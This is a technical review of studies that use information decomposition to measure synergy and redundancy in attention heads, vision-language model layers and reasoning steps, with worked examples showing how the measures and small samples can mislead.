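Something other than better vision may explain the largest gains. One ViGoRL model improved by 91 points on comparisons of generated images, so its accuracy must have started below 9%, whereas guessing between two images should give about 50%. Such a low score suggests a problem with how the model selected its answer, such as always choosing the same position.

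The gains by type of question are also only weak evidence that the intervention works by supplying missing visual information, though it clearly improves accuracy for some models. With settings chosen for each model and benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on questions that require looking at the image, 3.5 points on questions that the text alone can answer, and 9.6 points on questions that need both.

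### Two accounts of the same model

Xiu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both analyzed LLaVA-1.5-7B layer by layer but reached opposite conclusions about its final layer. Xiu and colleagues found that synergy rose and text-unique information fell there, while Wu and colleagues found that language-unique information dominated and synergy was small.

| | Xiu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
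|---|---|---|
| Language source | The question as input | The question tokens at each layer |
| Target | The answer that each layer's output would give | The task label or the score of the correct answer |
| Final layer | Synergy rises | Language-unique information dominates |

Both findings could be true. By a late layer, the question tokens may already contain information from the image. Wu and colleagues would count that information as language-unique because it is in the question tokens, while Xiu and colleagues could count it as synergy because the original question does not contain it.

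Early layers are harder to compare. Xiu and colleagues found almost no information there, but they read each layer's answer by applying the model's final output step to an unfinished embedding. If the answer letters score low, the confidence rule sets every atom to zero. They left out two larger models because this step gave no meaningful answers in the middle layers. Information may therefore appear late because that is when the answer becomes readable this way, and the model could have combined the image and the question much earlier.

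## Atoms between attention heads and between reasoning steps in language models

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token it can attend to and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

### How the synergistic-core study scores a head

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, as well as DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat, where they used experts instead of heads. Each model wrote 100-token responses to 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to descriptions of life underwater. The researchers then scored each head in five steps:

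1. Record the length (L2 norm) of the head's output vector at every generated token.
2. For every pair of heads, take their two current lengths as the sources and their two lengths at the next token as the target.
3. Decompose the information that the sources provide about the target.
4. Average the synergy and the redundancy over all pairs that include the head.
5. Rank all heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

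The third step uses integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which classifies information by the form it takes at the current token and at the next. At each token, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second head, or synergistic, so there are 16 combinations, or atoms. The study counts only information that is synergistic at both tokens as synergy, and only what is redundant at both as redundancy.

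The study's methods section gives the formula for I_min, but Riedl and Rosas write that the study used MMI. Rosas co-wrote both papers, so the results probably come from MMI.

The average score per layer was highest in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared in every model family and in DeepSeek's experts. The researchers also treated the pairwise values as connections in a network. The synergy network had shorter paths between heads, while the redundancy network had more separate clusters, as in the human brain. But both networks use the same pairwise atoms as the scores, so any error in those atoms would affect the networks too.

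### Two heads that never interact

MMI can assign high synergy to unrelated heads. Suppose each head's current length provides 0.5 bits about its own next length and nothing about the other head's. Together, the heads provide 1 bit about their next lengths. The natural reading is that each head has 0.5 bits of unique information, which stays in that head.

MMI sets each redundancy to the smallest of the mutual informations it compares, and the other atoms follow by subtraction:

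| Now \ next token | Redundant | Unique to head 1 | Unique to head 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unique to head 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unique to head 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Synergistic | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The study measures synergy by the bottom-right atom, which is 1 bit, and redundancy by the top-left atom, which is zero. Two heads that never interact would therefore look as synergistic as possible. If the heads had identical lengths instead, there would be 0.5 bits of redundancy and no synergy.

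The score may therefore separate heads whose lengths rise and fall together from heads whose lengths change slowly but independently. If so, the middle layers stand out because their heads are less coordinated, not because they integrate more information.

A simple null model could test this by pairing one head's series from one prompt with the other head's series from a different prompt. This would keep each head's own persistence but remove any interaction between the two. If the middle layers still scored highest, interaction would not be needed to explain the pattern. The study reports no such null model.

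### What the norm and the ranks add

The length (norm) of a head's output depends partly on how concentrated its attention is. If a head puts all its weight on one token whose vector has length 1, the output has length 1. If it spreads its weight equally over four such vectors at right angles to one another, the output has length 0.5. Two heads that both concentrate their attention at the start of each sentence could therefore appear redundant even if they attend to different tokens and pass on different information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

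Subtracting ranks causes a separate problem, because it discards the size of the atoms. Here are three invented heads, with rank 3 for the largest value:

| Head | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Head A has the most synergy, but head B gets the highest score. Head C is almost the same as head B but gets the lowest score. It therefore counts as the most redundant of the three, although it has nearly ten times as much synergy as redundancy. A low score in the early and late layers is therefore not evidence that redundancy exceeds synergy there.

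The study also rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing models, which makes the shapes easy to compare but hides how large the differences are. The pattern is probably not noise, since it recurs across models and develops during the training of Pythia-1B, but the claim that it reflects integration is doubtful.

### What the interventions add

The atoms cannot show which heads a model depends on, so the study's interventions are its most valuable evidence. In one test, the researchers switched off heads from highest score to lowest and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The damaged and intact models read the same text, so early differences could not build up. In all four models tested, this order changed the probabilities more than a random order did. High-scoring heads also mattered most in the test with noise on mathematics problems, described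 earlier.

In another experiment, they trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the highest-scoring half, the lowest-scoring half or a random half, five times each. With reinforcement learning, training the high-scoring half gave the best accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the low-scoring half. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, the results did not differ significantly.

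These standard deviations measure variation between runs, so an effect of 5.0 may not be a large gain in accuracy. With five runs per group, an effect of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, which is fairly weak evidence.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy matters for reinforcement learning because this kind of training promotes generalisation, whereas supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation. But the two experiments also differed in their training data, and both used only one model.

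The main weakness of all these comparisons is that high-scoring heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads come from all layers. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the layer.

### Redundant heads are not always backups

Adding noise to the most redundant heads did the least damage, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute to the robustness that redundancy provides. Mechanistic Validity's *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition*, a guide to a tool for analysing groups of model components, likewise interprets high redundancy between two heads as a backup structure, so removing one should have little effect.

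The atoms do not determine how removing a head affects the output. Suppose heads A and B carry the same bit, but the output depends only on A. Either head alone reveals the output, so PID gives 1 bit of redundancy and no unique information. Yet removing A destroys the output, while removing B does not change it.

Several other mechanisms have exactly the same atoms. In the table, removing a head means setting it to 0:

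| How the model computes the output | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A | Bit lost | No change |
| Copies B | No change | Bit lost |
| A or B | No change | No change |
| A and B | Bit lost | Bit lost |

In normal use A always equals B, so all four mechanisms give the same output for every input. Only "A or B" makes the heads backups for each other. With "A and B", the model needs both heads, as many people would expect of synergy.

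Backup can also exist without redundancy. Suppose head B stays at 0 while head A works, and carries the bit only when A fails. In normal data B never varies, so all the information is unique to A. Mechanistic Validity's guide predicts that nothing would compensate for the loss of a head with unique information, but here B does. The guide also cites the hydra effect, in which other heads compensate when a researcher removes one. PID can detect this kind of backup only if the data include cases where A has failed.

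Setting the heads to random, independent values before decomposing shows when the output copies one head, because all the information is then unique to that head. But it cannot distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", because swapping every 0 and 1 turns one into the other without changing any atom. For the same reason, removing a head by setting it to 1 swaps the table's last two rows, so whether a head has a backup depends on what replaces its output.

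The most direct test is to remove heads A and B separately, then together. If they are backups for each other, removing both does damage that removing either one alone does not. If neither matters, all three removals are harmless. Since low-scoring heads could be either backups or unimportant, the core study's results do not establish that redundancy protected the model.

The tool sorts each head's activation into eight bins by default, and its usage example has only 40 prompts. If each prompt gives one sample and the two heads are unrelated, more than half the samples would be the only one in their combination of bins. The pair would then appear to determine the output for those samples, so a sample this small can create spurious synergy.

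### Triples of heads

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) compares heads with a different measure. The theory treats heads as players in a game, but its simplifying assumptions reduce the calculation to joint entropies. For three heads, the result is interaction information, which is negative when redundancy outweighs synergy. The measure has no separate target, so it describes how the heads relate to one another rather than to an answer.

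Bouchaffra recorded which tokens each head attended to most while BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama processed 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every triple tested had negative interaction information, which the paper interprets as redundancy.

The estimates appear to have reached the limit set by the sample size. If a head produces a different sequence of attended tokens for each of 500 questions, its estimated entropy is ln 500 = 6.215 nats. Any pair or triple that includes this head has the same estimated entropy, because the 500 combinations are also all different. If every head does this, every pair has an estimated mutual information of 6.215 and every triple has an estimated interaction information of −6.215. In BERT's first layer, almost every pair has an estimated mutual information of 6.215.

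Unrelated heads would give the same estimates, because shuffling the questions separately for each head would destroy any relationship between heads but still leave 500 different combinations. The negative values are therefore not evidence of redundancy in BERT. The values reported for GPT-2 suggest nearly the same problem.

The study also scored each head in GPT-2 by adding its entropy to half its total mutual information with the other heads in its layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38.0. When fewer than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less than removal by score.

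This is some evidence that the score is useful. But when the joint entropies have all reached the limit, the score depends mainly on a head's own entropy, so the result may show only that heads whose attention varies little are safer to remove. In TinyLlama, the highest scores were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. This does not clearly support a synergistic core, because this score rises when a head shares information with others, whereas the core study's score falls with redundancy.

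### Repetition between reasoning steps

PID can also take pieces of text as sources. Halder and colleagues decompose a model's written reasoning with the current step as one source, all the earlier steps together as the other, and the final answer as the target.

A single piece of reasoning provides only one sample, so another language model generates up to 50 variants of each problem and its solution, changing the numbers but keeping the steps the same. A text encoder converts the steps and answers into embeddings, which k-means sorts into ten clusters for each variable. The convex programme described earlier then estimates the BROJA atoms.

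The repetition index for a step is

redundancy − η × max(unique information of the current step, synergy)

where η is a weight of at least 1. A positive value marks the step as repetitive. The index for a whole solution is the number of steps marked in this way.

In a synthetic test, the first two steps calculated 3x and 2y, and the answer was 3x + 2y. Adding more errors to one step lowered both its unique information and the synergy, which is evidence that the estimates respond to lost information.

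In real solutions, redundancy is harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, James runs x miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles per hour, and the answer is x/2 hours. Only x changes between variants, and the first step repeats it, so the first step determines the answer. In an exact decomposition, every later step would therefore be completely redundant. But the estimates for the fourth step, which calculates the answer, are 0.71 bits of unique information and only 0.36 bits of redundancy.

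The difference comes from the encoder and the clusters. The atoms measure how easily someone can read the answer from coarse groups of embeddings, not how much information the steps contain. That measure may be closer to what people mean by repetition, but it depends on the encoder.

Sample size is a more serious problem. If 50 variants fell independently and evenly into ten clusters for each variable, the plug-in estimates of mutual information with the target would average about 1.2 bits for each source and 2.8 bits for the pair, even though the true values are zero. Under the guideline from Lorenz and colleagues, the estimates would need more than 4,000 samples. Halder and colleagues use up to 1,000 in their worked examples but only the 50 variants in their larger experiments, and they report no shuffled null or bias correction.

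In the running example, increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 20 did not change which atom was largest at each step, but it raised synergy at the fourth step from 0.12 to 0.34 bits. Finer clusters can preserve more real information, but sampling bias would also produce this increase.

### Does the index detect repetition?

The best external test uses PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators marked redundant reasoning steps:

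| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repetition index | 61.9% |
| Similarity between embeddings | 51.6% |
| Reduction in uncertainty about the next token | 48.4% |

The index beats both alternatives, but 61.9% is modest for a choice between two labels. The paper does not give the proportion of redundant steps, so always choosing the more common label might do as well.

Halder and colleagues also found that longer solutions had higher repetition counts. On GSM8K, the rank correlation was 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. But longer solutions usually have more steps, and each step after the first can add to the count. If the method marked 30% of these steps at random, a four-step solution would have 0.9 marked steps on average and a ten-step solution 2.7. The study also grouped solutions by length and averaged the counts, which makes such a trend look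 stronger. The share of marked steps would be a better measure.

The team also used the index to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 1,000 problems, they chose between one solution from QwQ-32B and one from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Training on solutions with lower counts produced shorter reasoning, while accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%. This could be useful, but the paper doesn't compare this method with choosing the shorter solution.

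A repeated calculation can also be useful. In the running example, QwQ-32B finds the weekly distance and divides by the speed, then checks the result by finding the hours per day first. The index marks the check as repetitive because the answer has already appeared. If the first calculation had been wrong, the check might have caught the mistake. The comparison with length included only solutions with correct answers, so it cannot show how often such checks help.

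### Should claims of emergence require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas argue for using information decomposition to make claims of emergence precise. At present, "synergy" can mean an interaction between heads, a team of AI agents that outperforms its members, or a person who does better with AI than without it. Requiring synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome would give these claims a common test that they could fail. Researchers would also have to state the parts, the target and the timescale.

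I find the second benefit more convincing than the first, because the proposed tests are too easy to pass. One test is whether two parts have synergy about their joint future. The two unrelated heads above pass it under MMI, which gives them 0.5 bits of synergy, whereas BROJA gives them none.

Another test avoids choosing a redundancy measure by using a quantity V calculated from the whole system:

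Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(each part now; V later)

A positive Ψ is supposed to indicate synergy. Let V be the sum of the two heads' lengths, each Gaussian with variance 1. V provides 0.5 bits about its own future and each head provides 0.21 bits about it, so Ψ is 0.085 bits even though the heads never interact.

In a separate study that Riedl and Rosas summarise, Riedl applied these tests to groups of ten AI agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. Both tests were positive after bias correction. The experiments also included a null model for autocorrelation, the kind of control needed in the two-head example. But the study's second redundancy measure was I_min, which has the same weakness as MMI when the parts are independent.

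Riedl and Rosas argue for synergy between people and AI without estimating atoms. They take the AI's information about the outcome to be near zero on questions it could not answer alone, which forces its unique information and the redundancy to be near zero too. People still did better with the AI on these questions, which the paper attributes to synergy. But an AI that fails to answer a question can still provide information about the outcome, for example by correctly ruling out an option or completing half the working.

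Synergy is also common in random systems, and small samples inflate it, so a value above zero rules out very little. Riedl and Rosas recognise many of these difficulties, and in their reporting guidelines they call for a suitable null model, bias correction, more than one timescale, and a second redundancy measure that can disagree with the first. They also warn that synergy in observed data does not justify causal claims. The core study would meet few of these requirements apart from its interventions, although their paper presents it as a leading example.

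One of the paper's other testable predictions is that a reasoning model should need less synergy at each token than an ordinary model, because written reasoning spreads the work of combining information over many tokens. Riedl and Rosas propose comparing the two models' synergy–redundancy ranks. This comparison cannot work if researchers rank each model's heads separately, as the core study did, because the average score over all heads is then zero in every model. They would need to compare the atoms in bits, using the same text for both models and a matched null for each.
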